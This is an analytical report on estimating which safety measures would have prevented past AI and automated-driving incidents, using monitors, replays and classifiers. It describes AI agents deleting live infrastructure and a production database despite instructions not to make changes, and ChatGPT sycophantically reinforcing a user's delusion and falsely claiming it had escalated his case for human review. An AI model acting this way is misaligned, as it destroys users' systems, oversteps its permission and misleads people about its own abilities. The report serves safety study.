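# Intervention modelling: estimating which safety measures would have prevented specific AI incidents

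## What it means to ask what would have prevented an AI incident

Intervention modelling means estimating the probability that each of various safety measures would have prevented a past AI incident. The practice has barely begun for AI, but aviation bodies, hospital reviewers and child-health researchers already make similar estimates and use them to decide where to spend safety money.

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, a program in which a language model chooses commands and runs them. In one incident, it ran the command "terraform destroy" and removed the live infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, point out that news reports of such failures describe the outcome but rarely the mechanism. A deletion like this could come from a careless model, too much authority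 or a misunderstood task, and each cause has a different fix. A more careful model might have stopped to ask. Credentials without permission to delete would have made the command fail whatever the model decided. A confirmation prompt would have let a person stop the command, but that person might have clicked "yes" without reading it. The claim that one of these measures "would have prevented" the deletion is about something that did not happen, and intervention modelling tries to estimate the probability that it is true.

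### Incidents, near misses, causes and interventions

Here, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found no consensus definition of an incident as of July 2025, and its own definition includes near misses. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* reserves "AI incident" for events that lead to actual harm and calls events that could plausibly lead to one "AI hazards". The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported cases, counts both as incidents. Its *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged "harm or near harm event". Legal definitions also differ. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and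 colleagues, 2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act bases its definition of "serious incident" mainly on realised harm, while California's SB 53 also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring, even if no one is harmed.

In one of Atherton and McGregor's examples, a bank employee steps in when a victim of a voice-cloning scam is about to transfer money, which counts as near harm. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down usually does not count, because a built-in safeguard contained the event. This rule makes sense for an archive of harm, but it means the archive includes the failures of built-in safeguards and omits most of their successes. An estimate of the safeguards' efficacy based on those records would be far too low.

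A contributing cause is a factor without which the incident would have been less likely or less severe. Most incidents have several, so two investigators can name different causes for the same incident and both be right. An intervention, or safety measure, is anything meant to prevent incidents or reduce their harm, whether technical, organisational or legal. Some researchers use a broader category. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a taxonomy of responses to AI incidents, counts apologies, condemnations and statements of intent as mitigations, although an apology could not have prevented the incident it followed.

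### From causes to a probability

The inputs to the method are the causes of the incident, each intervention's efficacy against each cause, and each intervention's coverage. Efficacy is the share of cases with a given cause that an intervention stops when it is present and working as intended. Coverage is the share of relevant systems or uses in which the intervention is running.

A measure's efficacy has to be estimated for each cause separately, because a measure that works very well against one cause may do nothing against another. Much work on agent security addresses prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. But 62 of the 72 incidents with real-world harm that Wang and colleagues rebuilt had no attacker, so even a perfect filter for injected instructions would not have prevented those 62.

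These inputs are used to estimate counterfactual prevention, the probability that an incident would not have happened if the intervention had been in place. Adding these probabilities across a set of incidents gives the expected number prevented.

For a safeguard that watches and reacts, efficacy splits into two parts, and the basic formula becomes:

chance of prevention = coverage × chance that the safeguard detects the problem × chance that someone or something acts on it in time

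Suppose, with invented figures, that a monitor runs on half of all coding agents, that it raises an alarm at 80% of dangerous deletions, and that 60% of those alarms lead somebody to halt the agent before the damage. Then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24. Over 50 such incidents the monitor would have prevented about 12. Making the detector perfect would raise 0.24 only to 0.30, while installing the existing detector everywhere would raise it to 0.48. (A detection rate of 80% may also be generous. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents.)

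The multiplication is valid only if each factor applies to the cases left by the previous one. The 60% must therefore be the response rate to alarms about fast deletions, not slow-moving billing errors. Similarly, coverage must be measured among the systems that have incidents. If careless companies skip the monitor and have most of the incidents, then fewer than half of the incidents occur on monitored systems, whatever the monitor's share of the whole market.

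Estimates for a single past incident can often leave out coverage. If DataTalks.Club had no monitor and we ask what one would have done, coverage is 1 by assumption and the answer is 0.48. The lower figure of 0.24 applies to the policy question of how much a programme that reaches half of all agents would have helped. Some interventions, such as removing the agent's power to delete, work without detecting anything, so a single efficacy figure replaces the last two factors. If two interventions would each have prevented the same incident, adding their totals counts it twice.

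### Probability of necessity

Even a well-measured efficacy figure answers a slightly different question from the one about DataTalks.Club. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of cause and effect, calls the quantity that matters for a single past event the "probability of necessity". Take an event in which a suspected cause was present and harm followed. The probability of necessity is the chance that the harm would not have occurred without that cause, given that both did in fact occur. When the suspected cause is a missing safeguard, this reads:

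probability of necessity = P(no harm had the safeguard been there, given that it was absent and harm occurred)

The probability of necessity concerns only the cases that lacked the safeguard and went wrong, whereas an average effect compares all cases that have the safeguard with all cases that lack it.

A safeguard's average effect can differ greatly from the probability of necessity, which is the chance that the safeguard would have prevented a harm that occurred without it. Suppose that 30 of 100 agent runs without a warning end in a deletion, compared with 10 of 100 comparable runs with the warning. The average effect is a reduction of 20 percentage points, but that average includes the 70 runs that went well without the warning. If the warning never makes matters worse, it would have prevented 20 of the 30 deletions, so the probability of necessity is two thirds. But the warning might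 instead prevent all 30 deletions and confuse the agent into a deletion in 10 runs that would otherwise have gone well. The trial results would be the same, but the probability of necessity would be 1. The trial alone cannot show where the probability falls between two thirds and 1, because nobody can observe the same run both with and without the warning. The lower limit is the difference between the harm rates without and with the safeguard, divided by the rate without it.

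The answer can also change with what investigators know about the particular case. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's production database, although the user had repeatedly told it not to make changes without permission. Reminders might work quite well on average, but another reminder is much less likely to work on an agent that has already ignored several.

Safety engineers have a method for estimating whether a change would have prevented a particular accident. In *A novel probabilistic approach to counterfactual reasoning in system safety*, Ruiz-Tagle, Lopez-Droguett and Groth (2022) start from a Bayesian network, a map of causes and effects with a probability attached to each dependence. They enter everything known about the accident, including that it happened, to revise the probabilities of the background conditions. Then they change the one factor in question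 and recompute the outcome under the revised conditions. They criticise earlier studies of gas incidents, storm outages and a cyberattack on Ukraine's grid for skipping the revision and so estimating an intervention's expected effect rather than its effect on a past event.

Ruiz-Tagle and colleagues modelled a gas explosion in Sun Prairie, Wisconsin, that killed one person and injured eight in July 2018. A contractor drilling for fibre-optic cable struck a gas main. The contractor had not given the legally required notice to the hotline that has buried pipes marked, and relied on marks made for another firm the month before. Federal investigators identified the missing notice as the root cause. In the model, a contractor digging under those conditions had a 25.75% chance of hitting the pipe, and with notice there would have been an 89.61% chance of no hit. Ruiz-Tagle and colleagues then considered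 the contractor's defence that the old marks were wrong. With wrong marks, the chance of a hit rises to 68.03%. More careful digging would have reduced it only to 60.75%, but giving notice would have reduced it to 11.85%.

That ranking is more useful than the verdict "but for the missing notice, no explosion". Critics of but-for reasoning say that it reduces tangled events to a single chain, and that investigators tend to stop once they have found a broken rule. Probabilities help with both problems, but only to the extent that the network is accurate. This kind of network also resamples any chance factors it does not model, so its answer only approximates Pearl's quantity. Ruiz-Tagle and colleagues advise against basing recommendations on a single value and prefer to compare scenarios. Their full pipeline model has 64 variables, and an investigator of AI incidents would need a comparable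 network covering AI models, permissions and users.

### Flagging it, stopping it, stopping the next one

After an incident, a company may announce that a new safeguard "would have caught it". That can mean the safeguard would have flagged the incident, would have stopped it, or will stop the next one, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Flagging is the easiest to check. A retrospective test runs the safeguard on the incident's records to see whether an alarm would have sounded. This gives only the 0.8 in the formula above. Whether the alarm would have stopped anything depends on when it sounded and who acted on it. A safeguard tuned to catch every past failure may also interrupt so much good work that people switch it off.

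In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) measured how much hindsight and prevention can differ, using agents that did back-office work for a simulated online shop. In the "autopsy" test, a second model read a failed run in full, including its outcome, and chose one action to replace. In the live test, a supervising model reviewed each irreversible action, such as a refund, before it happened and could replace one of them before the run's outcome was known. To score a replacement, Canale and Soulis restored the shop to its exact earlier state, put in the new action and let the original agent continue, repeating this five times. They then subtracted the success rate of a placebo, in which the agent's original action went through the same procedure, because some agents recover on a second try without help.

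A model's skill at explaining a failure afterwards was a poor guide to whether it would have prevented that failure. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at explaining failures but the weakest of the five live supervisors, and its scores on the two tasks differed by 14.5 points on the same runs. This evidence is limited because the failures were unintentional mistakes by small models in an artificial shop, and the top scores for explaining failures were too close together to rank.

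To gather evidence about future incidents, Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline and paired each with a control that differs only in lacking the hazard blamed in the report. For the Replit deletion, the software tests use the live database in the incident version and a temporary one in the control. Current models wiped the live data in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions. The same setups can also test defences. Checks that match the text of a forbidden action let part of the harm through once an attacker rephrased it, so a filter written to block the command from one incident may stop that incident but miss a later one in which the command is worded differently.

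Warnings that named the specific hazard and its consequence worked much better. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, they cut harm to 2%, compared with 83% to 98% for a note of the same length that left the hazard out. For a past incident, the hazard can be taken from the incident report, but for a future one, a person or program has to find the hazard before anyone can write the warning. The 2% does not include the chance that they fail to find it.

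### What researchers estimate so far

The July 2026 survey by Sidhu and colleagues gives a fair picture of the study of AI incidents at that time. It covers definitions, taxonomies, monitoring, reporting and analysis. Analysis here includes causal reconstruction of single incidents (including a 2024 proposal by Simon Mylius to use language models to draw up fault trees), the search for patterns across many incidents, and forecasting. Sidhu and colleagues say that the main goal of incident analysis is to prevent future incidents, yet no step in their pipeline estimates how much any intervention would help prevent them. None of the open problems they list for analysis concerns such estimates either. Their reporting template has fields for suspected contributing factors and known safeguards, but none for what would have prevented the event.

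Other work from 2026 has different aims. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) sort types of harm into phases such as "endemic and unmitigated" or "rare and mitigated". This assesses all controls together and does not assess individual incidents. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), from a US government workshop in May, McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, lists hindcasting, nowcasting, forecasting and common data fields among the tasks ahead. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) catalogue 487 agent-related events and state that their records cannot support estimates of how well controls work. For 390 of the events, the sources contain no information on how the controls performed.

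The replications by Wang and colleagues, published in November 2026, include the missing step. Across five current models, agents repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% without it. The models caused no harm with user confirmation or data-flow tracking, although confirmation would work less well with a tired user who approves everything. These are average effects, but they are unusually informative about necessity because the mistake was so rare without the hazard. Even at 18% against 1%, the lower limit described earlier is 0.94. The limit is this high largely by design, because Wang and colleagues accept a control only if even a reckless agent cannot cause the harm in it.

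It is then uncertain whether a rebuilt setup and today's models resemble the originals. Wang and colleagues had no access to the companies' logs, and they filled in details missing from the reports with neutral defaults. They also measure a defence's effect when it is switched on, but not its coverage, which is how many real deployments have it switched on. No published work on AI incidents appears to combine all three inputs into an estimate of how many incidents a measure would have prevented.

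## Automated driving: re-running a fatal crash and counting crashes after a recall

Automated cars log their speed, position and sensor readings throughout a trip. Engineers can use these logs to rebuild a crash in far more detail than a news report allows, change one component and run it again. Companies and regulators also count crashes after a new system or a fix is on the road, so researchers can sometimes compare a prediction with what happened.

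### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with an automated driving system developed by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group. One employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last ten seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

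The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph. At that speed the car needed about 2.1 seconds of full braking to stop. But the software kept reclassifying her, from vehicle to unknown object and back several times, and then to bicycle. Uber had designed it to discard an object's tracking history at each change, so it repeatedly treated her as a new object with no known direction of travel. It predicted that she would stay where she was or move along the next lane with the traffic. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

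The software did not place Herzberg fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking to avoid violent stops for false alarms, and it expected the operator to step in. No alert sounded when the pause began. When it ended, the car could not have stopped in time without braking harder than Uber allowed, and Uber had also ruled out hard braking that would only make a collision less severe. The car sounded an alert and started to slow gently. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

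The operator's phone was streaming a television show. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone, including five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing causes. Uber's test division had no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the video, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's. The other contributing causes the NTSB listed were Herzberg's crossing, possibly affected by methamphetamine, and Arizona's light supervision of testing.

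### Would the factory brakes have saved her?

The Volvo came with a forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians, but Uber's setup switched them off whenever its own system was driving. For the investigation, Volvo simulated how both systems would have responded. It created 20 versions of the crash by varying Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle, and assumed that the operator did nothing. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before. The simulated car missed her in 17 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

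Her chance of survival in the model was probably higher than 17 out of 20, or 85%, because an impact below 10 mph is much less dangerous than one at 39 mph. The 85% figure also assumes that the 20 versions, which are a spread of plausible approaches, were equally likely, and nobody established that.

Volvo's model also made a collision easier to avoid by assuming that Herzberg walked in a straight line at constant speed. In the 17 misses, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the actual crash, she looked over her shoulder at the car about a second before impact. If she had stopped in its path, some of those misses could have become low-speed hits. The braking figures are also slightly optimistic. The NTSB lists the pedestrian function as working up to 43 mph and cutting speed by up to 28 mph. The Uber car was travelling between 43 and 44 mph when the brakes would have come on, so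 a 28 mph reduction would have left it at about 15 mph. To get an impact speed below 10 mph, Volvo must have modelled stronger braking than the listed limit or a slower car.

The most important assumption in Volvo's simulation is that the sensors were ideal. Uber and Volvo had considered their two systems incompatible because the radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals. The brake module also had no rule for choosing between commands from two systems. If Uber had simply left the factory system on, the sensors might have been far from ideal. After the crash, Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on a rule for the brakes, and from December 2018 it tested with both systems running. The simulation therefore supports making the two systems compatible before testing on public roads, which takes more work than leaving the factory system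 on.

Physical tests partly support the simulation. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, ran a standard 2017 XC90 at the speed of the Tempe crash towards a dummy crossing the track with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. The tests used real sensors, but without Uber's radars beside them. The NTSB wrote that the factory system "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash, which seems about right, perhaps slightly cautious.

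Uber also simulated the crash, using its software from September 2018. In the simulation, the car recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted her path, braked and avoided her. This is weak evidence about future crashes, because Uber's engineers had spent six months fixing the faults that this crash exposed. A text filter written to block the command from one known incident has the same weakness.

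Removing the one-second pause from Uber's emergency-braking rule would have achieved little on its own, although the pause looks in hindsight like the worst feature of the design. Uber's other rules capped how quickly braking could build up, at 5 metres per second cubed. If the car had skipped the pause and braked as hard as those rules allowed, a rough calculation from the recorded speeds gives an impact at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. With the cap also raised to 20, the value Uber adopted afterwards, the impact speed falls to a little over 20 mph.

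The NTSB also considered what an attentive operator could have done. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, with Herzberg in plain view under the streetlights. A driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time. But some measure would have had to keep the operator attentive. One candidate is the camera system that Uber installed after the crash, which chimes when the operator looks away for several seconds. The operator looked down 6 seconds before impact, and the last moment for full braking was 2 seconds before impact. A chime after three seconds would have left her one second to look up, understand and brake, and a chime after four would have left her no time.

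That calculation understates the camera's benefit. On her first lap, more than 23 minutes earlier, the operator had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. The camera system also reports such lapses to a supervisor, so it might have ended the habit on an earlier shift. A replay of the final seconds leaves out this benefit. No one simulated a second crew member, regular video checks or a proper safety plan either, although the NTSB traced the crash largely to their absence. Replays produce numbers for brakes and software because these can be simulated, and a ranking based only on those numbers would leave out most of what the NTSB thought had gone wrong.

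Compatible factory brakes, better tracking software and an attentive operator would each probably have prevented the same death, so adding their probabilities of preventing it would overstate their combined effect.

### Seventy-two fatal crashes in Chandler

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has applied the same idea to a whole city's fatal crashes. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) tested whether Waymo's software, in a human driver's place, would have avoided crashes between human road users. They started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017, and kept 72 after excluding cases with missing files, unsuitable vehicles, unmapped roads or speed limits above 45 mph.

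An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police files without knowing that Waymo was the client or what the reconstructions were for. Scanlon and colleagues then replaced one driver at a time with simulated Waymo software. The software replaced the "initiator", who made the first unexpected move, in 52 simulations and the "responder", who had to react to it, in 39. Nineteen crashes were simulated in both roles, so the 91 results come from 72 crashes.

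Timing is the hard part of such a substitution. Waymo's software keeps to the speed limit, so if it takes over from a driver who was speeding, it reaches the junction later and the two cars miss each other by luck. Scanlon and colleagues therefore adjusted the starting point in two-vehicle crashes so that the cars would still collide if neither reacted. They also assumed the other driver would take no evasive action, ran every case five times and kept the worst result.

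In the initiator role, the software avoided all 52 collisions. This result follows almost directly from the design, because the human initiators had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned across oncoming traffic, and software that works as designed does none of these things. The responder role is a harder test, and there the software avoided 32 of 39 collisions and reduced the severity of four. The other three, in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, were unchanged. In nine of the responder cases, a pedestrian crossed the car's path without right of way, as Herzberg had, and the software avoided all nine collisions.

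Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021), written for the public, summarised this as avoiding or mitigating 100% of crashes except those in which the car was struck from behind. The four mitigated cases varied widely. In the best, the estimated risk of serious injury fell from 11% to 0.7%, while in the worst it fell only from 48% to 37%.

The figures also assume that a Waymo was present in each crash. Suppose a tenth of the cars in a city were Waymos, spread evenly through the traffic. In a tenth of two-car crashes like these, a Waymo would take the initiator's place and the crash would not happen. In another 9%, a Waymo would be only the responder, and it would avoid roughly four out of five of those crashes. The fleet would therefore prevent about 17% of the crashes, even though each car performs nearly perfectly in the simulator.

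An obvious objection is that Waymo was assessing its own software. All six researchers were employees, and outsiders cannot repeat the test because the driving software, the simulator and the sensor model belonged to the company. The blind reconstructions and the worst-of-five rule guard against some kinds of favourable choice, but less against shared blind spots. Scanlon and colleagues used a single reconstruction of each crash, mostly without the surrounding traffic, and modelled the sensors at their average performance. They acknowledge that some collisions were avoided by small margins and could still have happened. In Tempe, the fatal weakness was that Uber's car classified a woman with a bicycle inconsistently at night, and a model of the car with average perception might well have shown it stopping.

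The 2021 study compared the software with the drivers who had crashed, some of whom were probably drunk, tired or looking elsewhere. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) added a model of an unimpaired human driver who always watches the road. In 16 conflicts from reconstructed fatal crashes, Waymo's software removed 93% of the serious-injury risk and the model driver removed 84%. Most of the software's advantage over the original drivers in those conflicts would therefore also have come from sober, constant attention.

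Waymo uses a related method for near misses involving its own cars. When a test driver takes over, engineers simulate what the software would have done from the car's position and speed at that moment. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes a problem that affects any replay built on recordings, which is that the recorded vehicles reacted to what the human driver did. If the simulated car brakes earlier, the recorded car behind it won't respond and may drive straight through it. The engineers then have to simulate the other driver too, so the result depends partly on a model of how people react. Replays of software agents have the same problem when other people or programs were involved.

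### Predictions against measured crash rates

Waymo's cars have since driven enough miles to test parts of the prediction. By the end of June 2026, they had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 instead of 58. Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off, or roughly 78 instead of 435. These counts include crashes that other people caused.

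A peer-reviewed study of the first 56 million miles broke the reductions down by type of crash, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the main figures. They can be set beside the Chandler simulations:

| Type of crash | Simulated roles in which the software avoided the collision | Measured reduction in crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 53 of 57 (93%) | 96% |
| Pedestrian | 16 of 16 | 92% |
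| Cyclist | 4 of 4 | 82% (cyclists and motorcyclists together) |

The agreement is encouraging, but the columns measure different things. The simulations estimate whether the software would have avoided crashes that killed someone. The measured rates cover mostly less severe crashes and include any that the software itself started, so they are better evidence about new kinds of failure. Scanlon and colleagues said that a study of human crashes cannot reveal the new ways in which an automated car might fail, or how people might misread what it is about to do. Any new failures that have appeared on the road have been too few to cancel the gains.

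Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes* examined 45 serious crashes and found that the one most clearly Waymo's fault involved a wheel coming off. The Chandler study could not have included such a crash because it replaced the drivers without changing the vehicles.

TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an outside check on Waymo's overall crash rate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. This 68% reduction is smaller than Waymo's headline figures, though differences in mileage, method and the crashes counted could explain the gap. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos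 Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data are much harder to sort through for automated cars than for human drivers. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, so the results may not apply elsewhere.

The prediction is still mostly untested for deaths, the outcome the Chandler study examined. Scanlon and colleagues cite estimates that showing a statistically significant effect on fatal crashes would take more than 10 billion miles of driving, and Waymo has driven less than 3% of that.

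### Tesla's recall

Unlike a robotaxi, Tesla's Autopilot needs a human driver to supervise while it steers and keeps its distance from other cars, so a safety fix may have to work by changing what that person does. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. It set aside about half, for reasons such as missing data or another driver's fault, and sorted the remaining 467 into three groups. In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard. In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions. In 111, it left the road after the driver accidentally disengaged the automatic steering.

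In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States. The remedy was a software update that made alerts more prominent, added checks on the driver's attention and suspended Autopilot's steering for people who repeatedly failed those checks. An intervention model would begin with the 211 crashes, because reminders to pay attention are most relevant to them. Even a perfect reminder would address about 45% of the 467 crashes. Clearer alerts might also help drivers who had disengaged the steering by accident, but they would do little to prevent crashes in which tyres lost grip on a wet road.

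In April 2024 NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a "recall query", an inquiry into whether a remedy is adequate. Crashes had continued in updated cars, and the agency soon counted 20. Its own tests of updated cars had also raised concerns. Part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it.

The twenty crashes after the update show that it did not prevent every crash. Estimating how many it prevented requires the number of miles people drove on Autopilot before and after it. Suppose, hypothetically, that relevant crashes fell from 10 a month before the update to 5 a month after. If people used Autopilot as much as before, the update may have halved the risk. If the extra alerts annoyed them into using Autopilot half as much, the risk per mile on Autopilot did not change. There might still be fewer crashes overall, provided that the same people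 drove no worse by hand, but that would be because they used Autopilot less, not because the attention checks made it safer.

The crash count is also incomplete. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly received automatic reports of crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags go off in only about 18% of crashes reported to police. A count that isn't adjusted for miles driven can also show the wrong trend. For automated cars in the AI Incident Database, Abraham and colleagues found a slight upward trend in raw incidents and a downward one per million miles, although neither was statistically significant.

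Without mileage data, investigators can still learn something from the mix of crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) takes this approach to driverless cars. If the rate of one type of crash falls faster than the total rate, that type must also shrink as a share of all crashes. For Tesla, investigators could check whether collisions with clearly visible obstacles became rarer after the update relative to crashes it should not affect, such as those in which another car hits a Tesla from behind. If drivers just used Autopilot less, both kinds should fall together. The comparison would show whether the update had its intended effect, but not how many crashes it prevented.

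The Tempe crash and the recall show that a simulated result can be far from the benefit on the road. Volvo's result of 17 out of 20 assumes that automatic braking is switched on, but in Uber's test cars it was switched off during automated driving. Tesla sent its update to the cars, but drivers could decline or undo part of it. A forecast for either measure would have to account for how much it is actually used.

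People may also change their behaviour in response to a measure that stays in place. The NTSB cites research showing that people get worse at noticing an automated system's failures as those failures become rarer. In a hypothetical test fleet, operators catch half of all dangerous situations and the rest end in a crash. Emergency brakes that stop 85% of those crashes, as a naive reading of Volvo's result would suggest, cut the crash rate from 50% of dangerous situations to 7.5%. If the operators come to rely on the brakes and catch only a fifth of the situations, the rate is 12%. The brakes are still well worth having, but they prevent 76% of the original crashes instead of 85%. Volvo's simulation could not have shown this difference, because it modelled an operator who did nothing.

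## ChatGPT and delusional users: running safety classifiers on a past conversation

A chatbot conversation leaves a complete written record. Anyone with the transcript can run a safety classifier on it and see which messages it flags, with much less guesswork than Volvo needed to reconstruct the Tempe crash. But the user is much harder to simulate than a braking car. A researcher can have the model write a different reply at any point, but nobody knows what the user would have done after reading it.

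### The Brooks transcript

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old father in Toronto with no history of mental illness, spent three weeks in long conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT. He came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could take down the internet. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, who summarised the case for a psychiatry podcast, write that he had started with thought experiments. He repeatedly asked whether the discovery was real, and ChatGPT reassured him more than fifty times. Fortune (2025), citing the New York Times, reports that he broke free of the belief with help from Google's Gemini chatbot.

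Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for nearly four years, analysed the transcript of more than a million words with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) describes how Brooks tried to warn OpenAI once he realised what had happened. ChatGPT told Brooks it had escalated the conversation for human review, but OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no way to do this. Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team about the psychological harm he had suffered, and the team replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him. He wrote back twice with more detail, but OpenAI still did not engage with his report.

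Adler then tested the past conversation with classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. They came from a joint project between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, which OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* presented in March 2025. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025) reports that in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness, in this case as a genius who could save the world. It is unclear whether OpenAI was running such classifiers at the time. According to Futurism, Adler concluded that the company could have seen the warning signs with its own tools.

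OpenAI published the classifiers about two months before Brooks's conversations, so nobody could have fitted them to the case, unlike the repaired software Uber used to re-run the Tempe crash.

The percentages are hard to interpret, though, without the same figures for ordinary conversations. A student who asks ChatGPT to check correct homework should get steady agreement, and a model that flatters everyone will affirm the uniqueness of people who are well. If half of all conversations at the time had scored as high as Brooks's, an alarm set at that level would have flagged all of them. Adler also chose a conversation that he knew had ended badly, and hindsight can make warning signs look clearer than they were. A fairer test would run the classifiers on a few thousand comparable conversations and have someone set the alarm threshold without knowing which ones ended badly.

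The share of flagged messages also does not show when an alarm would first have sounded. An alarm on the second day might have come before the belief took hold, while one on the eighteenth would have come after most of the harm. Anyone with the transcript could find out by running the classifiers on the messages in order and noting when the number of flags crosses a threshold set in advance.

Adler concluded that OpenAI should run its classifiers on live conversations and look for users at risk. He also recommended prompting people to start new chats more often, and searching conversations by concept, because keyword searches miss harmful exchanges that use unexpected words. He further advised making ChatGPT answer honestly about its own abilities and giving the support team enough staff to deal with people in crisis. Better support would not have prevented Brooks's ordeal, since he wrote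 to OpenAI only after it was over, but a team that read his report properly might have found the same pattern in other people's conversations.

### The test missing from the GPT-4o release

Classifiers of this kind monitor a model that people are already using. A company can also stop a harmful model before release, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which the company failed to do so. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

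OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. The company believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

The update generally scored well on OpenAI's fixed sets of prompts, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. The safety tests focused mostly on harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style than sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, which it says is one reason it missed the problem. It chose to launch because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and the next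 day OpenAI began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

A pre-release test prevents harm only if the company holds the model back after a bad result. A reasonable sycophancy test would probably have detected this change, since OpenAI could see it within two days of the full release. It is less certain that a bad score would have stopped the launch. OpenAI already tested for hallucination and deception, but it used those results more to track progress than to block a release, and it might have treated a sycophancy score the same way. It had also let favourable user results outweigh its testers' unease, though a poor score would have been harder to dismiss. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

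The missing test would probably not have helped Brooks, because his conversations took place in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn the update and gone back to an earlier GPT-4o. A test that only compared the update with that earlier version would have treated the earlier version as acceptable. To protect him, OpenAI would have needed an absolute standard strict enough to fail a model already in use.

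### After the flag

A flag would have helped Brooks only if the response to it worked. Suppose the chance of a flag over three weeks of such messages was 95%. The classifiers would then have had about a 10% chance of preventing the harm if the response works one time in ten, and about 67% if it works seven times in ten. Almost all the uncertainty is therefore about whether the response works, which Adler's test did not examine.

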